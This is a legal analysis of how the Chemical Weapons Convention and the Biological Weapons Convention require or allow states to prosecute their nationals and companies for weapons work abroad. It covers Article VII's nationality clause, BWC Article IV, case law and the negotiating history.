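# Nationality jurisdiction over conduct abroad in the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions

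## How a state can punish what its nationals do abroad

Nationality jurisdiction is a state's power to apply its criminal law to what its nationals do in other countries. Most criminal law applies only within a state's own territory, and states use this power for a limited range of offences, such as torture, bribery of foreign officials and work on chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, requires every state that has joined it (a State Party) to make violating its ban a crime for the state's nationals wherever they act. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, also requires national measures but does not expressly require states to apply them to their nationals abroad.

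Suppose a chemist who is a citizen of a State Party to the CWC moves to a country with no law against chemical weapons, perhaps because it never joined the treaty or because it joined but its parliament never passed the necessary statute. The chemist makes a nerve agent there.

Both conventions bind states and do not themselves make an individual's conduct a crime. Article I of the CWC forbids each State Party ever to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. The BWC forbids its parties to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep germs and toxins of types or in quantities that have no peaceful justification, and the weapons and equipment meant to deliver them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the CWC's body in The Hague, cannot prosecute anyone, and it told the United Nations that prosecution is a matter for national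 courts (OPCW 2014). The treaties apply to individuals only through an implementing law, the national statute or code provision by which a State Party gives effect to the treaty.

### Which states could charge the chemist

The ordinary ground for a criminal charge is territorial jurisdiction, a state's power over conduct that takes place wholly or partly on its territory. The country where the laboratory stands has that power, along with the evidence and the suspect, but its law contains no offence to charge. The chemist's home state might also have territorial jurisdiction. Ryngaert explains in *International jurisdiction law* that states claim it when any constituent element of a crime took place on their soil. A chemist who ordered the ingredients before leaving might therefore face a charge at home for that part of the project, depending largely on how the home statute defines the offence.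 If the chemist did nothing towards the project before leaving, the home state has no territorial basis for a charge.

If the nerve agent poisons somebody, the victim's state may claim passive personality jurisdiction, which is the power to try a foreigner for a crime abroad because the victim was a national. Ryngaert calls it arguably the most controversial ground of jurisdiction. Common law countries, whose legal systems descend from England's, long opposed it and now support it mainly for terrorism. It also suits a weapons treaty badly, because the conventions forbid making and keeping a weapon even before it has harmed anyone.

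Universal jurisdiction needs no link of territory or nationality. States claim it for a short list of crimes that includes piracy, genocide, war crimes and torture, and most national codes that provide for it still require the suspect's presence in the country. The CWC neither requires nor forbids it. According to the OPCW, a limited number of states had written it into their implementing laws by 2011, among them Sweden, Belgium, Finland, Indonesia, Liberia and Switzerland. Elsewhere a prosecutor would have to charge the use of the weapon as a war crime or a crime against humanity, which hardly fits a chemist whose product nobody has used. (There is also a protective principle, for foreign acts that threaten a state's security or the working of its government. It would help only a state that the chemist was plotting against.)

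That leaves the chemist's own state. Nationality jurisdiction requires no victim and no act on home soil, and Ryngaert describes the principle as "largely uncontested". But until relatively recently, as The Commonwealth notes, most states punished only crimes committed on their own territory, and this was particularly true of states with English-derived law. In a country with that tradition, the chemist is likely to be safe from prosecution there unless the legislature has expressly applied the weapons offence to conduct abroad.

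Lawyers disagree more about why states should have this power than about whether they have it. The old argument, based on allegiance, is that a state protects its nationals abroad and they owe obedience to its laws in return. Critics answer that a crime committed far away need not disturb public order at home, and some reject the principle for that reason. Ryngaert thinks that goes too far. People who commit crimes abroad may commit them again after they return, and the country where they acted may expect their home state to take some responsibility for them. A more practical argument is that some constitutions forbid the extradition of citizens. If a chemist poisoned people abroad and then flew home to such a country, foreign courts could not reach the chemist, and only the home state could prosecute.

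### The *Lotus* case

The leading judgment on jurisdiction arose from a collision on the high seas between the French steamship *Lotus* and the Turkish steamship *Boz-Kourt*. Eight Turkish nationals died in the accident, on 2 August 1926. When the *Lotus* reached Istanbul, the Turkish authorities prosecuted Lieutenant Demons, its French officer of the watch. The two governments took their dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice. France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule of international law that allowed the prosecution, while Turkey argued that it could go ahead unless some rule forbade it. In 1927 the judges divided equally, and the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

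The judgment, which WorldCourts reproduces in English, contains two propositions that later lawyers have treated very differently. First, a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a specific rule permits it. Second, a state acting on its own territory has "a wide measure of discretion" to apply its laws and the jurisdiction of its courts to events elsewhere, except where a particular rule prohibits it.

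In *Lotus*, Turkey prosecuted Demons, who was French, so the case did not concern jurisdiction over a state's own nationals. The court treated the Turkish ship as Turkish territory, held that the offence had taken effect there, and left open whether the victims' nationality alone would have been enough. Its reasoning still supports jurisdiction by the chemist's home state. The judges also described a stricter theory, under which criminal law is territorial and every exception needs a permissive rule, and they gave jurisdiction over a state's own nationals as an example of such an exception. A state can therefore charge its own citizen for conduct abroad under either theory.

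In *Lotus*, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may apply its laws to conduct abroad unless international law prohibits it. Ryngaert writes that state practice instead follows a 1935 Harvard research project, which required a recognised ground for every claim to jurisdiction. The court also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless international law permits it, and this remains the standard statement of the law.

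### Making the law and enforcing it

The standard terms for the distinction in *Lotus* are now prescriptive jurisdiction, the power to make a law that covers certain conduct, and enforcement jurisdiction, the separate power to arrest, search and punish. A parliament can make it a crime for its citizens to produce nerve agents anywhere in the world, but its police cannot enter a foreign laboratory, seize the flasks or arrest the chemist without the host country's consent.

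States have broken this rule. Israeli agents abducted Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, from Argentina in 1960, and the UN Security Council objected. The United States had a suspect named Alvarez-Machain abducted from Mexico, and in 1992 the US Supreme Court held that the abduction did not prevent his trial. The second case shows that an unlawful capture does not always prevent prosecution, but the capture remains unlawful.

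A prosecutor who stays within the law can instead request extradition, which means formally asking the host country to hand the chemist over. The host may have no treaty with the home state, or may refuse because the chemist has broken none of its laws. Otherwise, the prosecutor has to wait until the chemist comes home, where the police can make an ordinary arrest.

Even with the suspect in custody, the prosecutor may need evidence from abroad, where the laboratory, its records and the witnesses remain. Getting it requires mutual legal assistance, in which one state gathers evidence at another's request. Article VII of the CWC, as reproduced on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, obliges States Parties to afford one another "the appropriate form of legal assistance". This does not bind a host country outside the treaty, and the phrase gives States Parties considerable discretion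 over what help to provide. Electronic records may be easier to get, because some states, mostly Western, now order internet companies to produce data that they control but store abroad. Ryngaert regards the legality of such orders as unsettled.

### Double criminality, second trials and official immunity

Double criminality requires an act to be a crime both where the person did it and in the state that prosecutes or requests extradition. Many states attach this condition to their nationality jurisdiction, though Ryngaert finds no indication that international law requires it. The condition would defeat the case against the chemist, because the host country has no matching offence. A legislature can leave it out. *Transnational Surrogacy, Active Nationality Principle, and the Legitimacy of (Transnational) Criminal Law* (di Martino, 2025) discusses an Italian draft law that aimed to punish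 citizens for surrogacy abroad without the usual limiting conditions.

The rule against double jeopardy, or *ne bis in idem*, bars trying someone twice for the same act, but it applies mainly within a single legal system. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights includes the rule, but the UN committee that monitors the covenant interprets it as barring only a second trial in the same state. If the chemist is acquitted abroad, he or she can therefore still be tried at home unless domestic law or another treaty prevents it, as the Schengen rules do among European states.

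If the chemist works for the host government, immunity may prevent prosecution, since officials can generally claim immunity from another country's criminal courts for their official acts. In May 2026 the International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, adopted draft articles that remove this immunity for nine crimes. The list in Völkerrechtsblog's *Of Continuous Controversies and Unfinished Tasks* (2026) includes war crimes and crimes against humanity but not the mere making of a weapon. States dispute even these exceptions. The Lieber Institute's *ILC Draft Articles on Immunity of State Officials* (2026) lists Austria, Spain and Ukraine among the states that regard them as existing or evolving customary law, and Brazil, Japan, Russia and the United States among those that regard them as neither.

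### How a company gets a nationality

The chemist is a natural person, meaning a human being. An employer is usually a legal person, an entity such as a company that the law treats as a person. The CWC's duty to reach conduct abroad covers only natural persons. A state can choose to cover legal persons too, but it then has to determine which companies are its nationals.

The usual authority on a company's nationality is the *Barcelona Traction* case. Barcelona Traction was a holding company incorporated in Canada, and its subsidiaries produced and distributed electricity in Spain. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium brought a claim against Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, who, Belgium said, held 88 per cent of the capital. The International Court of Justice (1970) held that the general rule allowed only the company's national state to claim, and that this state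 was Canada. Traditionally, a company has the nationality of the state under whose law it is incorporated and where it has its registered office. The court acknowledged that some states require more before they will act for a company, such as a seat or centre of control on their territory, or substantial ownership by their nationals, but it found that no such test had gained general acceptance.

The case concerned diplomatic protection, in which a state brings a claim against another state for wronging its national. It did not concern criminal law, and the judges said that the analogy between companies and individuals holds "only to a limited extent". Lawyers borrow the test to decide jurisdiction because no other test is better established. Its weakness for that purpose is that founders choose where to incorporate. A firm that wants to do prohibited work can set up a subsidiary in a country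 with no law against it. Under the traditional test, the subsidiary is a national of that country, whoever owns it.

The International Court of Justice noted that national courts sometimes "lift the corporate veil", that is, disregard a company's separate existence, in cases of fraud or to stop the evasion of legal obligations, but it treated this as exceptional. Some states go further by statute and claim jurisdiction over foreign companies that their nationals control. The United States does so in its sanctions on Cuba. Ryngaert records that the practice has led to international protest, though the United States has not withdrawn it. Laws addressed to the parent company have met much less resistance. Since 2017, for instance, France has required large French companies to watch for human rights and environmental risks in their operations and supply chains abroad, a duty that falls on the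 company in France.

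## What the Chemical Weapons Convention requires

Article VII of the CWC requires states to legislate for their nationals abroad. Its first paragraph requires each State Party to adopt the measures necessary to implement the convention, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". Subparagraphs (a) to (c) add three specific duties, which concern the state's own territory, the places it controls, and its nationals wherever they are. Only the duty concerning territory mentions companies.

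Under subparagraph (a), a State Party must prohibit natural and legal persons on its territory from doing anything that the convention forbids a State Party to do, and it must pass penal legislation for this purpose. The law must apply regardless of nationality, so it has to cover a foreign chemist on a short visit and a foreign-owned factory. The same duty applies in "any other place under its jurisdiction as recognized by international law". Gestri (1991), in *Jurisdiction Over Private Extra-Territorial Activities Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, took a nearly identical phrase in the draft to include the state's private ships and aircraft, its internal waters and its territorial sea. He noted that foreign merchant ships have a right of innocent passage through the territorial sea, and that it was unclear whether the coastal state could stop one carrying weapon ingredients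 to a third country.

Subparagraph (b) requires the state not to permit prohibited activity "in any place under its control". The convention does not define control, but Gestri thought the word referred to places that a state controls in practice, such as occupied territory and military bases abroad. An army that found a nerve agent workshop in a town it occupied would have to shut the workshop down, whoever ran it.

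Subparagraph (c) is the nationality clause, which requires states to use nationality jurisdiction. Almost every phrase in its 32 words affects whom a prosecutor can charge.

### The nationality clause, phrase by phrase

A State Party must "extend its penal legislation enacted under subparagraph (a)". The legislature applies the existing domestic offence, with the same definitions and penalties, to nationals abroad, and does not have to write a new one. A state that never created the domestic offence has nothing to extend, so it breaches both the duty to enact the offence and the duty to extend it. The OPCW's *Compliance with Article VII* (1998), a note by its Director-General, advised that implementing laws had to provide for the extension explicitly, because states vary in how far they apply criminal law to their nationals abroad.

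The OPCW's *National Legislation Implementation Kit for the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2010), a collection of sample provisions, includes a clause on nationals' conduct abroad. If a national does something abroad that would be an offence at home, the clause treats it as having been done at home. Under that wording, double criminality would not defeat the case against the chemist.

The phrase "any activity prohibited to a State Party" defines the offence as anything the convention bans governments from doing. According to the 1998 note, the phrase refers first to Article I, which also forbids military preparations to use chemical weapons. Under the convention, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, farming, industry or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity suit that purpose. A citizen who makes a poison abroad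 for cancer research commits no offence. To convict a citizen of making a nerve agent abroad, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that it had no such purpose.

Prohibitions outside Article I can make prosecution easier. The OPCW kit contains a sample offence of producing a Schedule 1 chemical in the territory of a state that has not joined the convention, and it does not require proof of purpose. Schedule 1 lists the chemicals most closely associated with weapons, including nerve agents such as sarin. If the chemist's host country never joined, making the agent there would be enough to commit the offence.

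Some States Parties also punish conduct that obstructs the treaty's implementation, such as making false declarations or refusing access to inspectors. The 1998 note cites a 1994 commentary on inspections by Walter Krutzsch and Ralf Trapp, the forerunner of the standard commentary they later edited with Eric Myjer. The OPCW reported that, until then, attention to cross-border prosecutions had focused on one hypothetical offender, an OPCW staff member who leaks confidential information from an inspection.

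The phrase "undertaken anywhere" has no implied exception. Gestri read the same words in the 1991 draft as covering areas beyond any state's jurisdiction and the territory of other states, including states not party to the treaty.

The clause covers only "natural persons, possessing its nationality". Each state decides under its own law who its nationals are. If a person has two nationalities and both states have joined the Convention, both must extend their criminal law to that person's prohibited conduct abroad. A state has no duty under this clause to cover someone who has lived there for thirty years without becoming a citizen.

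The closing words, "in conformity with international law", are the hardest to interpret. They rule out reading the clause as permission to send police abroad, but they cannot nullify it, since international law accepts nationality jurisdiction. They may also bring in the limits that some lawyers place on nationality jurisdiction. Gestri cites the jurist Ian Brownlie for the view that a state should not force its nationals living abroad to break the law of the country where they live. A ban on chemical weapons will rarely do that, because few countries order anybody to make them, but it could for a national who is a soldier or civil servant in a country with a weapons programme.

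### Helping someone else to do it

Article I also forbids a State Party to "assist, encourage or induce, in any way, anyone" to do what the convention prohibits. India has reproduced this wording in a schedule to its implementing law, *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*. Because helping is an activity prohibited to a State Party, the nationality clause also covers citizens who help. A citizen who recruits engineers for a foreign weapons plant, finds equipment for it or trains its staff should be subject to the same law as the people who make the agent.

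The people a national helps need not be breaking any law themselves, because the offence depends on what the convention prohibits a State Party from doing. A national who helps a government outside the treaty therefore commits the offence, even though that government never promised to give up chemical weapons. The August 1991 draft in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) already had the ban on assistance in Article I, so the negotiators were working with both provisions at once.

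How much a person must know to be guilty of assisting depends on the country. The OPCW kit leaves the level of intent blank and suggests options from intention to gross negligence. A trader who suspects where a shipment will end up and deliberately avoids asking could be guilty in one State Party but not another. The kit also covers conspiracy and attempt, which Article I does not mention.

### What the clause leaves to each state

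The nationality clause obliges a state to have a law, but not to prosecute in any given case. In 1998 the OPCW's Director-General read Article VII as requiring more, reasoning that a state's duty not to permit prohibited activity in places under its control "would certainly mean criminal prosecution of an alleged offender". That duty covers only places under the state's own control, so it does not apply to a citizen who worked in a laboratory under another state's control. The Director-General also wrote that a State Party has to respond when another party or the OPCW asks it to prosecute, a requirement the state can meet by refusing.

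The convention sets no minimum sentence. Officials who circulated model legislation in 1996 recommended penalties severe enough to deter and mentioned that some drafts included life imprisonment for the worst violations. The 2010 kit leaves the prison term and the fine blank. According to the 1998 note, "penal legislation" may involve administrative sanctions instead of criminal ones. A state that chooses light penalties may find it harder to get help from other states. The OPCW's *Legal Assistance Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2001) explains that states generally assist only with offences that carry at least a year in prison.

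The 1998 note found no generally accepted obligation to extradite. It added that a state which refuses to hand over a suspect "will be expected" to bring the suspect before its own courts. This expectation comes from a scholarly book on the duty to extradite or prosecute, and Article VII contains no such rule.

Universal jurisdiction is optional, as the OPCW told the United Nations in a paper first sent in 2011. The OPCW had found no state that had used it under a law implementing the CWC to prosecute anyone for using chemical weapons.

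That paper carries less weight in the chemist's case than it first appears to, because the OPCW analysed only the use of chemical weapons. Under one passage, states may go further only for acts "that may also constitute universal crimes". Using the weapons in war is such a crime, but making a flask of nerve agent may not be. The paper's conclusion is broader and covers prohibited activities in general. Sweden's criminal code is similarly broad and covers any crime against the convention.

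The nationality clause does not cover companies or foreign residents who act abroad. When the OPCW assesses whether a state has extended its penal law, it checks only whether the law covers natural persons with that state's nationality.

### Legal assistance under Article VII(2)

The duty of legal assistance in Article VII(2) applies to everything in paragraph 1, including the nationality clause. In its 2001 article, the OPCW took the word "shall" to mean that States Parties must respond positively to requests. It listed what a state might request, including finding a suspect, taking testimony, searches, the transfer of proceedings and extradition. The convention contains no such list and no procedure for making a request.

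In practice, assistance depends on other treaties, most of them bilateral. Some legal systems do not allow the authorities to help without such a treaty, even if the CWC requires it. The convention had 143 States Parties in 2001, so covering every pair of states would have taken more than 10,000 bilateral treaties. Existing treaties often exclude political offences and tax offences. The OPCW considered both exceptions inappropriate for chemical weapons crimes. It objected to the political exception because the convention recognises no just cause for such weapons, and to the tax exception because tracing money may be the main way to investigate these crimes.

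The lack of a domestic statute is probably a bigger obstacle to legal assistance than the lack of a treaty. States generally assist only when both countries criminalize the act in similar terms. Suppose the chemist's host country joined the CWC but never passed a law to implement it. It owes the home state assistance under Article VII(2), but its courts may refuse because the chemist has broken no local law. International law does not excuse the host country, but the home state still doesn't get the evidence.

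In February 2001, participants in an OPCW symposium in The Hague considered a draft optional protocol that would have listed the forms of assistance, set procedures and limited the excuses for refusing. The drafters borrowed wording from existing crime treaties, hoping that states would find it hard to reject language they had already accepted for offences such as drug trafficking. The OPCW also saw the protocol as a partial substitute for nationality jurisdiction, because a state whose legal tradition made it slow to legislate for conduct abroad could still help another state that had jurisdiction on a different basis.

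The convention still has no such protocol. By 1998, Switzerland and, to a limited extent, the United Kingdom had taken the simpler course of authorising cooperation with foreign courts in their implementing laws. The 2010 kit also includes sample wording on cooperation, but this wording lets the authorities share information with another state only if the two have a reciprocity agreement, which brings back much of the original problem.

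### How the clause entered the treaty

Governments negotiated the CWC at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, working from a draft known as the rolling text. The 1990 version still had no provision on nationals abroad, although the treaty's reach across borders was already the subject of a law review article, Koplow's *Long Arms and Chemical Arms* (1990). Gestri described the drafting in November 1991, drawing on a paper that summarised consultations among the delegations. The delegations accepted territorial jurisdiction but differed over how far they were "able and/or willing" to enact penal provisions for their nationals abroad. They were then considering companies as well as individuals.

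The 1991 text contained the nationality clause, for natural persons only, in wording that was not yet final. The draft required states to "prohibit" the conduct on their territory but required penal legislation only in the clause on nationals. Read literally, it did not expressly require states to criminalize the conduct of foreigners on their territory. The final text corrects this by requiring states to enact penal legislation for their own territory and then extend it to their nationals' conduct abroad.

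Gestri concluded from the preparatory work that nationality was the only ground of extraterritorial jurisdiction on which the delegations could have reached consensus. He thought universal jurisdiction unrealistic because customary international law at the time still permitted states to develop and produce chemical weapons. The OPCW's later position on universal jurisdiction therefore reflects both the wording of the treaty and a change in customary law.

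Trade disputes probably had a lot to do with the omission of companies. In 1982 the United States forbade foreign subsidiaries of American companies to supply equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. The European Community protested that this violated international law, and Britain and France passed statutes that barred companies from complying. A court in The Hague ordered one American-owned subsidiary to deliver its equipment, holding that the firm had Dutch nationality. Gestri found it hard to imagine that governments with this history would write a similar power into a weapons treaty. He inferred this from their conduct elsewhere, but the inference is persuasive. He also saw that the omission would allow companies controlled by Western nationals to sell chemical weapons material from developing countries. Such companies, particularly in India, had reportedly sold large quantities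 to Iraq and other Middle Eastern states.

In early 1989 American officials and newspapers accused the West German firm Imhausen-Chemie of helping to build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta, Libya. Prosecutions followed, and in November 1990 Germany amended its weapons law to make work on chemical weapons a crime for Germans abroad as well. The Convention's nationality clause entered the draft at about the same time, but the timing alone does not show that the affair led to it.

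Rabta may well have made governments readier to accept the clause, but there is little evidence that it did. The Conference on Disarmament traced the wording of Article VII to consultations during its 1990 session, so negotiators were discussing the issue in the year that Germany changed its law, but the dates do not establish that either influenced the other. Gestri does not mention Rabta. Neither the 1991 report nor the Conference's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1992) lists a document whose title refers to the plant or to jurisdiction over nationals. However, titles are weak evidence of what delegates discussed, and much of the bargaining took place in consultations.

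### Five cases

The table applies the nationality clause to five variations on the chemist's case. In each, the home state is a State Party and the work takes place abroad.

| Who does the work | Does the duty apply? | What is open or disputed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A national | Yes, in any country | Little in the text; the home state decides whether to prosecute |
| A foreigner who normally lives in the home state | No | The state may choose to claim universal jurisdiction, and must act if it controls the place |
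| A company that a national owns | Not to the company; yes to the owner if he or she takes part or helps | Whether the general duty to adopt "necessary measures" requires more |
| A former national who has renounced citizenship | No, if the renunciation came before the work; probably yes, if it came after | The convention does not state when a person must hold the nationality |
| A national who works for a foreign government | Yes | Immunity, and the words "in conformity with international law" |

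The wording of Article VII(1) suggests that a state's duty to extend its criminal law to its nationals abroad does not cover companies. The negotiators wrote "natural and legal persons" in the territorial provision but only "natural persons" in the nationality clause, after consultations that had considered both. There is a counterargument based on the article's opening words. The three subparagraphs follow the phrase "in particular", so they are not a complete list of what a state must do, and a state that lets its companies make weapons through foreign subsidiaries is arguably not implementing the convention. Gestri asked in 1991 whether states should have to lift the corporate veil to prevent this, and left the question open.

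The clause covers activity undertaken by persons "possessing its nationality", which most naturally refers to nationality at the time of the act. Otherwise a chemist could finish the work, renounce citizenship and escape the law. The duty does not cover someone who renounces citizenship before acting, even solely to avoid the law.

The clause makes no exception for nationals who serve a foreign government. Some legislatures have anticipated the defence that such a person would raise. Botswana's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition)* act, for example, has a section headed "Official capacity or superior orders not a defence". However, a parliament cannot unilaterally remove an immunity that international law gives to another state's officials.

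## Biological weapons: the 1972 convention and Resolution 1540

If a microbiologist went abroad to grow anthrax for a weapon, the home state's duty would come from the BWC, which opened for signature in 1972, two decades before the CWC. The BWC deals with national law in one sentence, Article IV. It obliges each State Party, in accordance with its constitutional processes, to "take any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" anyone from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring or keeping the items that Article I bans. The duty applies "within the territory of such State, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The article does not mention nationals, companies or criminal law.

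Each state decides which measures are necessary, and the results vary widely. Pearson and Sims (1999), in *Article X*, compared two of the earliest implementing laws. Britain's Biological Weapons Act 1974 allows life imprisonment and an unlimited fine. Belgium's 1978 law set a prison term of eight days to one year and capped the fine at 100,000 francs, but it also let the state confiscate the prohibited items, a power the British act did not mention. Pearson and Sims thought both countries had done what Article IV requires.

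Article IV covers fewer activities than the CWC, leaving out transfer, assistance and use. Article III forbids states parties to transfer biological weapons to anyone, or to help other states and international organisations make them, but Article IV does not require governments to impose that ban on private persons. A citizen who recruits technicians for a foreign biological weapons laboratory might therefore escape liability under a statute that copies Article IV word for word.

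The parties, who meet roughly every five years to review the convention, have dealt with part of this by interpretation. In 2011 the BWC Review Conference reaffirmed that any use of germs or toxins for non-peaceful purposes is "effectively a violation of Article I". The United Nations, in its guide to implementing the convention, advises states to make transfer and assistance criminal offences too.

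### Two readings of "under its jurisdiction"

Whether Article IV covers the microbiologist depends on the words "under its jurisdiction". On the broader reading, a state has jurisdiction over its nationals wherever they are, because international law lets it make laws for them. The home state must therefore prohibit the microbiologist's work. The wording allows this reading, because Article IV of the BWC has no equivalent to the CWC's phrase "any other place", which ties jurisdiction to a location. The convention's purpose also supports it, since a state that lets its citizens make biological weapons across the border is not taking every measure necessary to prevent their production.

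On the narrower reading, jurisdiction and control refer to places, as in the CWC. Jurisdiction covers the state's ships and aircraft, for example, and control covers land it occupies. Territory, jurisdiction and control then each have a separate meaning, even though none of them refers to nationals.

The broader reading would also make Article IV too broad. International law lets a state legislate for some foreigners abroad, such as those who plot against its security. If everything a state may regulate were "under its jurisdiction", Article IV would oblige it to legislate for those foreigners too, and there is no sign that the parties intended that.

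British practice supports the narrower reading. Britain helped to draft the BWC and is one of its three depositaries, the governments that hold the treaty's official records, but its 1974 act did not originally apply to British nationals abroad. Pearson and Sims (1998), in *National Implementation Measures*, reported on a government white paper from July of that year. In it, the government acknowledged that British law on biological weapons was less comprehensive than the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, which already covered British persons overseas, and saw a strong case for bringing the two into line. Parliament did so only in 2001, when it added a section on acts abroad to the 1974 act. Britain therefore lacked the kind of law that the broader reading requires for a quarter of a century. One state's practice cannot settle what a treaty means, but nothing suggests that Britain thought it was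 in breach.

The CWC also supports the narrower reading. Its negotiators used the word "jurisdiction" in the clause on places and still thought they needed a separate clause for nationals. The narrower reading is probably correct, and a State Party whose law does not cover its nationals' conduct abroad probably does not breach Article IV, though the article does not prevent a state from covering it.

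The white paper also described a loophole that affects any state relying on nationality jurisdiction. English common law makes it an offence to help somebody commit a crime. But if a British citizen helped a foreigner make a chemical weapon overseas, the foreigner had committed no crime under English law, so the British citizen had assisted no crime. The government proposed an offence of helping a foreigner make chemical weapons abroad. Parliament created one in 2001 that also covers biological weapons.

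### What the Review Conferences ask for

In 2011 the BWC Review Conference called on the parties to adopt "legislative, administrative, judicial and other measures, including penal legislation", that would apply on their territory and under their jurisdiction or control. It also called on them to apply these measures "to actions taken anywhere by natural or legal persons possessing their nationality", but only "if constitutionally possible and in conformity with international law". The United Nations cites the Sixth Review Conference in 2006 and the Eighth in 2016 for the same understanding.

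The words "or legal persons" cover companies, which the CWC's nationality clause leaves out. The conferences did not explain how to decide which companies possess a state's nationality. Britain's 2001 amendment, which the United Nations reproduces as an example, uses place of incorporation. It applies the act abroad to any "United Kingdom person", including British nationals of several kinds, Scottish partnerships and bodies incorporated under the law of a part of the United Kingdom. This leaves out a British company's foreign subsidiary, so a prosecutor would have to show that the parent company or a British individual had committed an offence.

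A Review Conference declaration can affect how the BWC is interpreted, but it is not a treaty and cannot add obligations. Under Article XII, the conferences review how the convention is working. Amendments require the separate procedure in Article XI and bind only the states that accept them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take account of later agreements between the parties about its meaning. The International Law Commission concluded in 2018 that a decision of a conference of parties can be such an agreement if it shows that the parties agree in substance on an interpretation.

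A declaration's effect therefore depends on what the conference claimed in the particular passage. When the 2011 conference described the use of germ weapons as a violation of Article I, it was stating what the treaty already meant. Its passage on nationals begins with "calls upon", which is how conferences phrase a request. A state cannot normally excuse a breach of a treaty by citing its own constitution, so the parties would have had little reason to include the condition about constitutions if they believed that Article IV already required them to cover nationals. The passage also lists nationals after territory, jurisdiction and control, as something additional. The declarations thus count against the broader reading of Article IV.

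These recommendations still have some practical force. A government that wants its law to cover its nationals' conduct abroad can tell its parliament that the parties have recommended this by consensus, and foreign governments would find it hard to object to the resulting law. The United Nations, in its guide, advises states drafting such laws to "consider establishing jurisdiction" over prohibited acts committed abroad by their nationals, including companies.

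The BWC has no equivalent of the OPCW, so nobody checks whether its parties comply. The BioWeapons Prevention Project, which reports on the convention's meetings, noted that the small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva can fill only some of that role and depends heavily on voluntary contributions (BWPP 2023). The parties exchange information each year on their laws and laboratories, but many submit nothing, and the unit has no mandate to tell a state that its law is inadequate.

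### The nationality clause in the draft protocol

Governments tried to repair these weaknesses with a binding protocol. In 1994 a special conference set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate it, and the group took much of its article on national implementation from Article VII of the CWC. In the July 1998 version, which Pearson and Sims reproduced in their 1998 paper, the third subparagraph would have required each state, in conformity with international law, to prohibit "natural persons possessing its nationality" from carrying out "any such activity anywhere". The April 1999 version was worded slightly differently but had much the same meaning.

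Both versions put the clause in square brackets, which negotiators use for text they have not agreed on. Another pair enclosed the whole list of specific duties, so the states had not agreed even on this wording of the duty to prohibit biological weapons work on their own territory. The only undisputed part of the paragraph was a general promise to take any necessary measures, which added little to Article IV.

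The draft protocol was also weaker than its model, the CWC, which requires states to extend their penal legislation to nationals abroad. The draft required them only to "prohibit" the conduct. In the 1998 version, two bracketed phrases mentioned penal legislation, one in the opening sentence and one in the subparagraph on territory. By April 1999 only the second remained, so even with the nationality clause intact, a state might have complied with an administrative ban that carried no criminal penalty. The draft also said only that a party "may" provide legal assistance when another asks, whereas the CWC says it "shall".

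Pearson and Sims wanted the brackets removed. They pointed out that the OPCW could compare each party's law with an express duty and report which parties had not extended their law to nationals, which nobody could do with a phrase such as "any necessary measures". They answered the worry about sovereignty by saying that the text set no penalty and left each country to follow its own legal tradition. They also feared that a text softer than the CWC's might suggest that biological weapons mattered less than chemical ones, when their potential for harm was greater. They concentrated on penal legislation in general and said less about nationals abroad, who raise a harder question for governments whose criminal law traditionally stops at the border.

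The same hesitation had appeared during the chemical weapons talks. Pearson and Sims quote a paper that Walter Krutzsch presented to a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989. The paper recorded wide acceptance that a state should bind everybody under its jurisdiction and control, with criminal penalties. The sentence that extended these rules to all citizens, wherever they lived, was in square brackets. By January 1991 the draft CWC had a clause on nationals that was close to the final one, so the disagreement could be overcome. The biological weapons talks ended before it was clear whether the same would happen there.

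| Text | Whom it covers abroad | What the state has to do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CWC, Article VII(1)(c) | Natural persons | Extend its penal legislation | Binding on the parties |
| Draft BWC protocol, 1998 and 1999 | Natural persons | Prohibit the conduct | In brackets, never adopted |
| BWC Review Conferences, 2006, 2011 and 2016 | Natural and legal persons | Adopt measures, including penal legislation, if its constitution allows | A request |

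Of the three texts, only the non-binding one mentions companies. This may be partly chance, since the texts come from different decades and negotiations, but governments may also be more willing to mention their companies in a request than in an obligation.

The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention*, a few parties, most prominently China, Iran and Russia, still attribute the BWC's weaknesses mainly to that decision. American officials mainly objected that the protocol's declarations and visits would expose defence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. The nationality clause was lost with the rest of the text, but it does not seem to have been a reason for the rejection. Guthrie (2007), in *Rising Out of the Doldrums*, described BWC diplomacy as stalled for the next several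 years, until the Sixth Review Conference produced a more positive result.

### The Working Group since 2023

In 2022, the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate covers seven subjects, including national implementation, and allows it to propose "possible legally-binding measures", so it could in principle revive the nationality clause. BWPP (2023) mentioned suggestions that a new binding instrument might specify which domestic legal provisions states need, but also recorded a long-standing view that no single model suits every legal system.

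The group decides by consensus, which has slowed progress. UNODA, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, recorded that the group failed to reach consensus at its December 2024 session. The chair then circulated the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October. Its five paragraphs on national implementation encourage states to strengthen, review and update their laws on disease surveillance and on the oversight of dual-use materials, technologies and science (those with both peaceful and military uses). They also recommend codes of conduct, national contact points and training. They do not mention criminal law or nationals abroad, so on this subject the draft recommends less than the Review Conferences did between 2006 and 2016.

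The draft does not withdraw the earlier understandings, so they remain in place. A separate paragraph on new technologies refers to national measures to "prohibit and prevent" the intentional misuse of biology. This wording resembles Article IV's but does not settle how far that article extends.

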